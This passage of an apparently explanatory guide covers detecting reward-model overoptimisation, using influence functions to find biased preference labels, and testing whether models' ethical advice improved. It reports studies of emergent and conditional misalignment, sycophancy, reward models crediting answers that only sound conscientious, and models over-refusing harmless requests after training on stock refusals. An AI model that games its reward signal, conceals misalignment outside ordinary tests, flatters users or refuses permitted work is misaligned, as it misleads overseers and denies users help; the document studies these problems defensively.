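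- **The judge gives credit for things that aren't there.** *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit". The developer can take some criteria that the judge marked as met and look for the sentence that meets each one.
- **The judge becomes less stable.** When the DeepMind model judged pairs of arguments written by people, the share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 29.9% to 38.5% after training.
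- **A second reward model stops agreeing.** If the two started from different language models, a score that rises on only one of them is suspicious.
- **More answers fail a factual check**, such as the test for location data.

When the experts confirm a problem, the developer should go back to the last version of the language model that the experts preferred and ask them to label some of the later answers that the reward model overrated. Those answers show the reward model's current mistakes, so they are probably more useful training data than another batch from the starting model. The developer can then retrain the reward model and continue training the language model, with a larger λ if the language model had drifted a long way.

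## Finding the training examples that most change behaviour

Suppose the developer has corrected some labels and retrained the reward model, but it still scores D above C. Thousands of older labels may be causing the same mistake, and some may have no obvious connection to consent or location data. To avoid rereading them all, the developer can estimate how much each training example contributes to the mistake and start with those that contribute most.

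To find the training examples that most change behaviour, the developer must first choose how to measure behaviour and whether to consider removing an example, changing its weight or reversing its label. A suitable measure here is the reward model's average loss on 100 expert-labelled pairs like C and D, in which one answer respects the user's consent and the other only sounds as if it does. The kind of change matters because removing an example can have a small effect when reversing its label would have a large one.

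Where to search depends on which model is causing the problem. If the reward model gives high scores to answers like D, the cause is probably in the labels it was trained on. If it gives them low scores but the language model still writes them, the cause is more likely to be in the language model's training data. The same methods work for both sets of training data.

### Retraining without one example

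The most direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn and see how the measure changes. With 10,000 examples and one hour per run, this would take more than a year on one machine. The results would also be hard to interpret, because removing one example often changes the measure less than the small difference that usually appears between two runs on identical data. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) points out that other examples often teach the same thing as the missing one.

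An influence function estimates the effect of a training example without retraining the model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues ask how a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and therefore its outputs, would change if a given text were added to its training data. The derivation relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.

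1. Training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss, so the gradient of the average training loss is zero.
2. The developer gives example i a small extra weight, ε. This adds ε × gᵢ to the gradient, where gᵢ is the gradient of the example's own loss. The total is no longer zero, so the best parameters are now slightly different.
3. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of the average training loss changes by H × Δ. H is the curvature, a table of numbers (the Hessian matrix) that shows how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move.
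4. At the new minimum, the two changes cancel, so H × Δ + ε × gᵢ = 0. Therefore Δ = −ε × H⁻¹ × gᵢ.
5. To find the change in the validation loss, multiply Δ by the gradient of that loss. Dividing by ε gives the effect per unit of extra weight.

The result is

influence = −(validation gradient) × (inverse curvature) × (example gradient)

The example gradient shows the direction and strength of this example's push on the parameters. The validation gradient shows which parameter changes would make the model worse at predicting the experts' judgements. The inverse curvature converts the push into a change in the parameters. When the training data as a whole tightly constrain a parameter, the curvature is high and a single example can hardly move it, whereas the same push moves a loosely constrained parameter a long way.

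In an average over N examples, each has a weight of 1/N, so removing one changes the validation loss by about −influence/N.

Papers differ on what a positive influence score means. When the measure is a loss, as it is here, a positive score means the example makes the model worse. Some researchers instead measure how likely the model is to give the desired answer, so a positive score means the example helps. A developer who confuses the two conventions will delete the best examples. Developers can easily check the sign by scoring the validation examples as if they were training examples, because on average they should come out as helpful.

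### A reward model with two parameters

This example uses invented numbers and a reward model with only two parameters. The first is the credit the model gives an answer for actually respecting consent, and the second is the credit it gives for conscientious wording. The curvature is 2 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, and the two don't interact. The validation gradient is (−0.4, 0.3), so the model would predict the experts' judgements better if it gave more credit for consent and less for wording.

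In example 1, the wording of the two answers is equally good, and an ethicist who has read the programmer's report prefers the one whose code waits for consent. Its gradient is (−0.5, 0). In example 2, the code in both answers is equally good, and the ethicist prefers the one with the more conscientious explanation. Its gradient is (0, −0.2). The influences are:

- Example 1: −[(−0.4) × (1/2) × (−0.5)] = −0.10
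- Example 2: −[0.3 × (1/0.5) × (−0.2)] = +0.12

Example 1 therefore helps and example 2 does harm. Without the curvature, the values would be −0.20 and +0.06, and example 1 would seem to matter more than three times as much as example 2. With the curvature, example 2 matters slightly more, because the rest of the training data only loosely determine how much credit wording gets.

Both effects are tiny. With 10,000 examples, removing example 2 would reduce the validation loss by about 0.000012, which is too small to detect. Only removing a large group of similar examples would make a visible difference.

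Reversing the label in example 2 would reduce the validation loss more than removing the example. Suppose the reward model gives the ethicist's choice an 80% chance of being preferred. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is proportional to the probability the model gives to the answer labelled worse, so reversing the label would change the gradient from (0, −0.2) to (0, 0.8). That is a change of 1, compared with 0.2 for removal, so the predicted reduction in the validation loss would be five times as large.

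But the label in example 2 isn't wrong. If two answers contain equally good code, it's reasonable to prefer the one with the better explanation. The reward model has overgeneralised from examples like this, and reversing their labels would train it to penalise good explanations. A better remedy is to add pairs in which a conscientious explanation comes with harmful code and the expert prefers the other answer. A harmful score is therefore a reason to read an example, but its label may be correct.

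### When the estimate is unreliable

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss is shaped like a bowl around it, and that the change in weight is very small. Large neural networks don't satisfy these conditions exactly. Bae, Ng and colleagues report in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence estimates match the results of retraining well for linear models but often poorly for neural networks. The LessWrong post *if influence functions are not approximating leave one out* adds that most training runs stop before they reach a minimum, so even a perfect estimate would describe a different situation from the developer's.

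Redundant examples cause another problem because, as Guu and colleagues explain, influence functions divide the credit among examples that teach the same thing. If 100 examples teach something essential, each may rank below a single example that teaches something unusual but unimportant. In the consent case, a hundred labels from ethicists that contain the same mistake about code could all have modest scores. The developer should therefore look for groups of similar examples well below the top of the list, and estimate the effect of changing each whole group.

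Guu and colleagues proposed predicting the course of training instead of giving each example one fixed score. Their simulator learns from earlier runs how each training example changes the loss on a test example. The change can be partly proportional to the current loss, so if two similar examples each halve the loss, the first reduces it from 100 to 50 and the second only from 50 to 25. The rank correlation between the simulator's predictions and the real losses was about twice that of earlier methods. But the simulator needs records of how the loss changed after at least two training steps on every example, and the researchers used many more.

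### Finding biased labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiments, applying influence functions to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They used the helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF, which weren't about ethics and didn't come from ethicists.

They fine-tuned a reward model from Llama 3 8B, adjusting only about 42 million added parameters, but the curvature matrix would still have nearly two thousand trillion entries. So they used an existing approximation, DataInf, which replaces the inverse curvature with sums and products of the examples' gradients. Storing 100,000 of these gradients would take 15.6 terabytes, so they also compressed each one. The software shuffles a gradient's 42 million numbers, flips the signs of about half of them at random, divides the list into 65,536 equal sections and adds up each section. It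 uses the same shuffle and the same sign flips for every gradient. When the software multiplies two compressed gradients together, unrelated terms mostly cancel out, so the result is close to that of the full gradients.

The compressed gradients took up only 24.4 gigabytes. Producing them took 11.1 hours for 100,000 pairs, and computing all the influences then took about 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. A developer can therefore store the gradients once and then test many behaviours quickly.

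Min and colleagues tested whether the scores could detect bad labels by deliberately reversing some. In one set of 15,000 pairs, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another, they reversed 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, the one that two AI models judged to flatter or agree with the user more. They then calculated each label's influence on the loss for a validation set without the bias. The validation set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic answer.

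The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reversed label is scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen untouched one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Similarity of internal representations (better of two versions) | 0.582 | 0.560 |

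This is clearly better than the alternatives, but such a score still produces many false alarms when bad labels are rare. At the setting that caught 80% of the reversed length labels, it also flagged about a third of the others. Roughly 790 of the 5,500 flagged labels were reversed, or one in seven. For sycophancy, about one in 16 were. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been bad labels that were already in the data.

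Min and colleagues checked this by running the method on the original labels, with nothing planted. Two of the researchers and two other people judged the 100 most harmful pairs and 100 random ones, without seeing the original labels.

| Pairs judged | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
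| Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

An expert who reads the top 100 for length will therefore find over three times as many wrong labels as one who reads 100 at random, which is a good use of expensive time. But reversing all 100 labels automatically would correct 47 and spoil 38.

The researchers tested automatic reversal. In the set with planted length bias, they reversed the 9.84% of labels with the most harmful scores and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% where they had preferred the longer one. These figures imply an accuracy over all pairs of about 47% before and 49% after, which is no better than chance. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers had chosen which labels to reverse using the same pairs on which accuracy rose. The results for sycophancy are more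 encouraging, with combined accuracy on the two test groups rising from 64% to 70%, but that test favoured the method in the same way.

### The validation set decides what counts as a mistake

When Min and colleagues searched for length bias using a validation set in which people had preferred the longer answer, the AUC fell to 0.202. This is far worse than guessing, because the method flagged labels that favoured short answers. An influence function finds labels that conflict with the validation set, even when the validation set is wrong. If ethicists who can't read code label the validation set for the consent example, the search will flag the training labels that correctly prefer C to D. The ethicists should therefore see a programmer's factual report before labelling the validation set, even if the developer can't afford reports for the training data.

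The validation examples should also resemble the training data. When the researchers took them from HelpSteer2, which has different kinds of prompts and uses answers from a newer model, the AUC for detecting length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620. The set can be small. Detection of length bias stopped improving at about 50 examples, and detection of sycophancy at about 100.

Min and colleagues also tested whether a few expert labels could help a non-expert judge better, and they simulated both labellers. Real annotators had scored the answers in HelpSteer2 for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated labeller weighted these four scores differently and preferred the answer with the higher total. The "expert" gave correctness the most weight and counted verbosity slightly against an answer. The researchers tried five versions of the "non-expert", most of which gave far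 too much credit for complexity and verbosity.

The non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs and the expert labelled 432. At first, the two would have agreed on about 73% of the non-expert's pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on the non-expert's labels and calculated how each label affected the model's loss on the expert's labels. They split the non-expert's labels at the median into a more helpful half and a more harmful half, then trained a simple classifier to predict from the four scores which half a label was in. The classifier's weights became the non-expert's new weights.

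The labels' agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, and even 50 expert-labelled pairs were enough to adjust the weights accurately. But the accuracy of the reward model trained on them rose by only 2.2%.

The simulation also made the task easier than it would be with real people. Both labellers saw the same four scores and differed only in how they combined them, whereas an ethicist and a programmer may disagree about what an answer does. A real person also can't adjust to thousands of influence scores. A more realistic version would show a programmer the 20 labels that conflict most with the ethicists' and ask what those labels have in common.

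### Cheaper ways to rank examples

Several simpler methods avoid calculating the curvature.

| Method | How it ranks a training example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Whether its gradient points the same way as the validation gradient | Ignores how firmly the other examples hold each parameter in place |
| Training-run tracing (TracIn) | How much the validation loss fell when training used it | Gives more credit to whichever of two similar examples came first |
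| Similarity of internal representations | Whether the model represents it in the same way as examples of the behaviour | Finds related examples, whether or not they caused the behaviour |

Following every step of a training run would be slow, so in practice TracIn compares gradients at a few saved versions of the model. Comparing representations is useful for finding all the examples about a subject such as location data, but C and D would both rank high because they discuss the same subject. This may be why comparing representations did little better than chance at finding biased labels.

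Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, compared gradient similarity with an influence function for finding harmful training pairs among about 8,500 pairs of short summaries judged by crowdworkers. They calculated each pair's effect on 100 validation pairs, removed the worst pairs and retrained a small reward model. Removing 10% of the data using the influence function raised accuracy by 1.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant because the test had only 1,000 pairs. Gradient similarity found harmful pairs about as well as random removal did.

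Gradient similarity was better than the influence function at finding helpful pairs, the opposite of the result for harmful pairs. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the influence function's top 30% left it at about 56%. The researchers suggest that curvature matters more for harmful examples because these conflict with the rest of the data. This fits the worked example, where leaving out the curvature hid how much harm example 2 did, but the explanation is speculative and rests on one small experiment. The researchers had also removed the original posts to save computation, so the reward model judged summaries without seeing the posts they summarised.

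### Rewriting works better than deleting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite recent studies in which deleting the training examples ranked as influential often worked little better than deleting examples at random. They tested whether the problem was the ranking or the deletion.

They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples. The target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as how long until AI takes over the world. For each model, they used an influence function to select the 1,600 examples that seemed to help most and the 1,600 that seemed to harm most. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the answers. One AI model wrote the target answers and another judged the results, with no ethicists involved.

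Deleting examples and doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the answers with statements such as "I am unable to provide a useful response" made the models decline more often, and replacing them with statements of willingness to help did the opposite. For the largest model, the share of unanswerable questions it declined was:

- 46.9% with the original data
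- 50.2% after rewriting 1,600 random examples
- 59.7% after rewriting the examples ranked most helpful
- 63.3% after rewriting the examples ranked most harmful

So the ranking was useful for choosing which examples to change, even though deleting them had little effect. One reason may be that, as in the worked example, an answer the model doesn't expect changes it much more than one it has already learned. Luo and colleagues also found that rewriting the harmful examples changed their estimated influence from negative to positive, which in their convention means from harmful to helpful.

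On the smallest model, using the influence function to choose which training examples to rewrite had larger and more lasting effects than the other methods tested, including gradient similarity and similarity of internal representations. One problem with choosing examples by their representations was that many of the selected answers were already refusals, so there was little to improve.

Rewriting the examples also made the largest model decline more questions that it could have answered. Of the questions it declined, 68% were unanswerable, down from 77% with the original data. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, rewriting the examples ranked most helpful raised the model's score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88. But its score fell from 0.52 to 0.25 on XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests that only look dangerous. The replacement answers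 were stock refusals, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to refuse too much.

An ethicist could write a better answer to each selected prompt, like C in the consent example. This would take longer than choosing a stock phrase, but the influence ranking limits how many answers the ethicist has to write. The experiment dealt with answers used to fine-tune a language model. For the preference pairs that train a reward model, the nearest equivalents are correcting the label and adding a better answer to the pair. Nobody seems to have tested whether these also work better than deletion.

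### Why the search must include programmers' data

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that a developer who wants to correct a model's ethical behaviour should search more than the ethicists' labels. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code when the prompts hadn't asked for it. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

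Answer D closely resembles the harmful training data, because the engineer receives code with a hidden fault. If programmers approved hundreds of similar answers and the developer fine-tuned a language model on them, the damage might extend beyond location tracking. This is only an analogy, since Betley and colleagues did not use a reward model or experts' preferences.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could connect the code to the later behaviour. They took models that had already become misaligned, collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding, and compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example had a gradient more similar to those of the harmful answers than a random secure example did 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, which is too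 low to identify individual examples reliably, though the gradients still contained some information that a person comparing the code with the harmful answers would probably miss.

They then calculated compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in a public fine-tuning dataset, which took about an hour on eight processors, and removed the 20% most similar to unsafe answers. Training models on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%. The removed data included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic problems told as stories, and ordinary coding tasks, which an ethicist looking only for morally questionable text would have had no reason to remove.

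Some harmful examples also affect a model's behaviour much more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on 5,900 examples of bad advice. After training on bad career advice, one model gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions, as judged by another AI model. The table shows the results of removing a fifth of the examples and retraining.

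| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

A classifier of harmful content was less useful, because removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. The advice that sounds worst isn't necessarily the advice that does the most damage. But even removing the most influential fifth of the examples left the model badly misaligned, and a model trained only on examples with low influence also became misaligned. A developer who finds a batch of answers like D should therefore correct the whole batch, even if a few of them account for much of the effect.

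The most influential examples differ between models. Paulo and colleagues found that a ranking worked best on the model that had produced it, although rankings from other models still helped. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, two models from the same family shared only 42% of their 1,600 most helpful examples, but the smaller model's ranking was much better than a random choice for rewriting the larger model's data. A developer can save computation by searching with a small model first, as long as they retrain the full-sized model before trusting the result.

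### From a ranking to a confirmed correction

For the consent example, the whole search could go as follows.

1. **Choose the behaviour.** Collect about 200 pairs like C and D, using prompts like those in the training data. Ethicists label them with the programmers' reports in front of them. Use half of these pairs for the ranking and lock the other half away.
2. **Rank the examples.** Include the labels from ethicists and programmers, as well as any cheaper labels from an earlier stage of training. Check the sign convention before looking at the results.
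3. **Read them.** Mix the 100 most harmful examples with 100 random ones, hide the scores and the original labels, and ask an ethicist and a programmer to judge them together. If they find about as many wrong labels in both groups, the ranking isn't working and there is no reason to continue down the list.
4. **Correct what is wrong.** If the labeller misunderstood the code, change the label. If the label is right but has taught the reward model too general a lesson, as in example 2, keep it and add new pairs that separate the two features. If the experts have a real moral disagreement, keep both verdicts.
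5. **Retrain.** Train at least three reward models on the corrected data with different random seeds, and three on data in which the experts corrected the same number of randomly chosen examples. Without the second group, the developer can't tell whether the ranking helped or whether any extra expert attention would have done as much. Paulo and colleagues used 12 runs for each comparison.
6. **Confirm the change.** Use the half of the validation pairs that the developer locked away, and compare accuracy on other kinds of prompts too. The length experiment shows why, since the correction there made the reward model worse at recognising good long answers.

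If the developer also changed the language model's training data, they need to test the model in more than one setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. In ordinary tests, the models seemed well behaved even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, resembled the coding data. Adding harmless conversations had hidden the misalignment in ordinary tests without removing it. The developer should repeat the questions about ordinary life inside a coding assistant, using the same system prompt as the engineer's version.

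## Testing whether the outputs got better

Reranking and training both raise the reward model's score almost by design, even if it overrates answers like D. In the SENSEI experiment, the reward classifier measured an advantage over simple fine-tuning, but crowdworkers saw almost none of it. To find out whether the answers improved, the developer needs judgements that don't depend on the reward model.

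### A blind comparison by new experts

In the basic test, an expert reads a steered and an unsteered answer to the same prompt, unlabelled and in random order, and judges which is better.

The test prompts have to be new, so they can't include any that the developer used to choose settings such as the number of draws or the size of the KL penalty. Some should be harmless requests that sound risky, since a steered model may have learned to refuse them.

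The test should also use new ethicists. If the ones who labelled the training data judge it, a win may mean only that the model has learned their particular tastes. The new ethicists still need a factual report on each answer, written by a programmer who doesn't know which model produced it.

The developer should measure usefulness separately, because ethicists who know what the code does may prefer B, the bare refusal, to A. If they do, and the unsteered model always writes A, a steered model that refuses every request would win every comparison. To measure usefulness, the developer should ask programmers or users whether the engineer could use the answer, run any code in it, and count refusals of harmless requests.

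The results should also be reported for each group of experts, as in this invented example.

| Judges | Preferred the steered answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 38 of 50 (76%) | 64–88% |
| Programmers | 22 of 50 (44%) | 30–58% |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50–70% |

The bottom row looks like a modest success, but the other two rows show that the ethicists clearly prefer the steered answers and the programmers may not. The new code may be worse, or the programmers may dislike being told about consent. The developer has to read their comments to find out.

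### What 60 wins out of 100 can show

The interval in the bottom row comes from the standard error of a proportion:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so for 60 wins out of 100 it runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. That only just excludes 50%, the result expected if steering made no difference. A more exact method puts the lower end at 49.7%, which includes 50%. The steering may have helped a lot or hardly at all. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many comparisons, so 240 wins out of 400 would give about 55% to 65%.

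The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Suppose the 100 comparisons come from five experts who each judged the same 20 prompts. If judgements of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 comparisons carry about as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 43–77%. Using 100 different prompts avoids this problem, but judgements from only five experts still show little about ethicists in general.

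The developer should set the number of comparisons in advance. Someone who keeps adding comparisons until the interval excludes 50% will eventually get a positive result even if the model hasn't improved.

### An AI against a newspaper's ethicist

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) ran a blind comparison with expert judges in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, but they compared an AI with a human rather than a steered model with an unsteered one. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers. All 20 were published after GPT-4's release, so that the model would not already have seen them. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that judges would compare the advice and not the writing style.

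Judges chose the AI's advice as more useful 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for people recruited online, 51.3% for MBA students and 55.5% for a panel of academics and clergy. But only 11 of the panel's members made these choices, and the interval for their result runs from roughly 34% to 75%, so it is compatible with a clear preference for either source.

In a larger experiment with 642 people recruited online, Meincke and colleagues tested how much naming the source of advice affects people's preferences. Before seeing any advice, participants said they would rather hear from a human expert in 72.6% of cases. When they saw both pieces of advice, they preferred the human's in 53.2% of cases with the sources named and 46.3% without. A seven-point difference would be enough to spoil most tests of steering. Knowing which answer came from the "ethical" model could sway an ethicist just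 as easily, either for or against that answer.

An earlier study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), used the same column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and Appiah on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and about equally nuanced. The study described the advantage as slight, according to a quotation in Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu's *Crocodile Tears* (2025). Meincke and colleagues add that the raters had no special knowledge of ethics, and that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

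Scientific American reported that the preprint described language models as having "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title refers only to *perceived* expertise, which is all that ratings from the public can establish. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a 2026 *Nature* paper about testing AI models' ethics, distinguished moral performance from moral competence in UAB Reporter (2026). A model shows moral performance if it gives acceptable answers, and moral competence if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," he said. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, because a model can imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

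How a model arrives at its advice matters even to someone who only wants good advice. A model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason will probably go wrong in cases where that reason leads to a different answer, and 50 newspaper dilemmas may not include such a case. May's example suggests how to look for one. The verdict on a lie to your spouse should depend on whether the lie is part of planning a surprise party, but not on whether you tell it on a Monday.

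Style is another reason to be careful with ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by undergraduates, without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's more highly. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to style. Steering can also make answers longer or more solemn. A developer could have another model rewrite some of the pairs of answers in the same plain style and at the same length, check that the content hasn't changed, and see whether new experts still prefer the steered answers.

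### Verdicts or reasons

A blind comparison shows which answer experts prefer overall. Most published tests of models' ethics instead check whether the model reaches the expected verdict. *Beyond Verdicts*, an AAAI-26 conference paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 studies published between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer from crowdworkers, experts or some other source. Only 27 assessed the quality of the model's reasoning, and three tested whether the model could tell when it needed more information.

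Snoswell and colleagues argue that matching verdicts is usually the wrong goal. On most complicated moral problems, reasonable people disagree, so there is no single correct answer to match. Merging people's verdicts doesn't create one, because the result depends on the rule for combining them, as it does with pooled labels. We don't expect other people to hold one particular set of moral views, only to be reasonable, and the paper proposes the same standard for models. A reasonable model

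- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range
- justifies them with adequate reasons
- treats morally similar cases alike
- makes understandable mistakes.

People can predict how such a model will respond to reasons and can cooperate with it, even when they would have decided differently.

They also object that almost every test gives the model a short story with the irrelevant details already removed. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. The one possible exception they found was the Jiminy Cricket study. The consent prompt has the same fault, since it mentions the consent screen. In real use, the line that sends the location might be one of 3,000 lines of code that the engineer wants the assistant to speed up. A developer should include prompts like that and check whether the steered model identifies the problem.

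Testing reasoning means breaking it into parts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether a model identifies the relevant features of a case, weighs them, connects them to moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and recognises what it hasn't been told. *Position* (2026) adds that a model may share people's values but be unable to work out what they require in practice. Answer D fails in this way because it praises consent and then ignores it.

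There is still a good case for verdict tests, because the verdict is often what affects people. Good reasoning about privacy does not help a user whose location leaks anyway. Some verdicts are also clearly wrong, and Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases. Their first requirement, that verdicts fall within an acceptable range, is a verdict test with more than one right answer. A developer could run this test by showing each verdict to five ethicists and failing the verdict only if at least four reject it.

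Verdicts are also harder to disguise with fine language. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models. AI judges sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning and put 86% in the top two, which appeal to abstract principles, compared with about 20% for people. Some models gave such reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons, and someone at any stage can defend either choice. But if almost every model sounds principled, developers can't use that to test whether a model's outputs got better.

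Results on reasoning tests also depend on what the model is asked to do. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* had models write marking rubrics for 100 of the *MOREBENCH* dilemmas instead of answering them. Rubrics from three leading models covered 84–89% of the content of the human experts' rubrics, whereas the same models' answers had scored only 68–72%. A model may therefore omit considerations from its answer that it could have named. However, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, also covered 86%, which suggests that the rubric-writing task barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

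Using an AI to grade the reasoning is cheaper but somewhat circular. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the developer would first have to know that the AI grader is good at noticing moral considerations, and compares the practice to students marking each other's homework.

The two kinds of test miss different problems. A verdict test can't detect when a model is right for a bad reason, and it can mislead if the developer picks the wrong statistic. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations, because the models rated good acts as better and bad acts as worse than people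 did. Those gaps would matter to a developer who blocks answers that score below a fixed threshold, but they would not show up in the correlation.

A reasoning test can fail to detect that a model's justification had nothing to do with its verdict. None of the 69 studies in the survey checked for this. One way to check is to remove the fact that the model gives as its reason and ask again. If the verdict and the model's confidence in it stay exactly the same, the stated reason probably had little effect on the verdict.

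### Changing the wording, the context and the reasoning mode

Several 2026 studies varied the question in this way and measured how often the verdict changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that retelling a story from another point of view changed far more verdicts than small edits did. It also varied the format of the question, using four models and 100 unedited stories. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%. The models changed only about 8% of their verdicts when asked exactly the same question again.

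Asking for ordinary advice instead of a choice from a list of verdicts changed 55% of verdicts. Another model inferred the verdict from each piece of advice, and two people who did this by hand agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the change is probably measurement error. But they agreed 89% of the time on whether the advice blamed the narrator, so error is unlikely to explain why the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A model that often blames the narrator in a multiple-choice test may rarely do so in conversation. Short additions written to sway the models changed about one verdict in ten.

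Changes in context are different, because some of them ought to matter. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then added context. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, others described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with family. They asked about each version 60 times, varying the wording and order of the options. Most changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

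A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found that their verdicts shifted about as much as the models' did. People responded most to family ties (12.2 points) and least to the explicit benefits (8.3), while most models responded most to the benefits. Models whose verdicts matched people's on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift the way people did. With only 20 dilemmas, the comparisons for individual models are very rough. It is also unclear whether models should match people here, since many ethicists would question whether smuggling medicine becomes more acceptable when the patient is your own child. Before testing a model, a developer should ask ethicists which way each change ought to move the verdict.

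Letting a model reason for longer doesn't reliably make its verdicts steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 scenarios to five models with reasoning mode on and off, three times each. The verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The moral theory the model named as its basis changed more often, on 9–19% of scenarios, which is another reason not to rely on stated reasons alone.

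With reasoning, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without it. Madur notes that this result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. Chance would also produce some of the rise, because he picked these scenarios for their disagreement, and agreement over all 100 barely changed. The models used very different amounts of reasoning, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, so the study can't show which model benefits most from it. In the format experiments, four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

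These results suggest a set of checks to run on both the steered and the unsteered model.

| Change | What should happen | In the consent example |
|---|---|---|
| None, asked five times | Gives the normal rate of change | The same prompt again |
| Wording or narrator | No more change than on repeats | A colleague describes the engineer's request |
| Format | The same verdict in every format that users will meet | "Is this acceptable?" and "Write the code" |
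| A fact that matters | The change that ethicists predicted | Users agreed to location tracking last week |
| Reasoning mode | No loss of quality in any mode on offer | Reasoning switched on and off |

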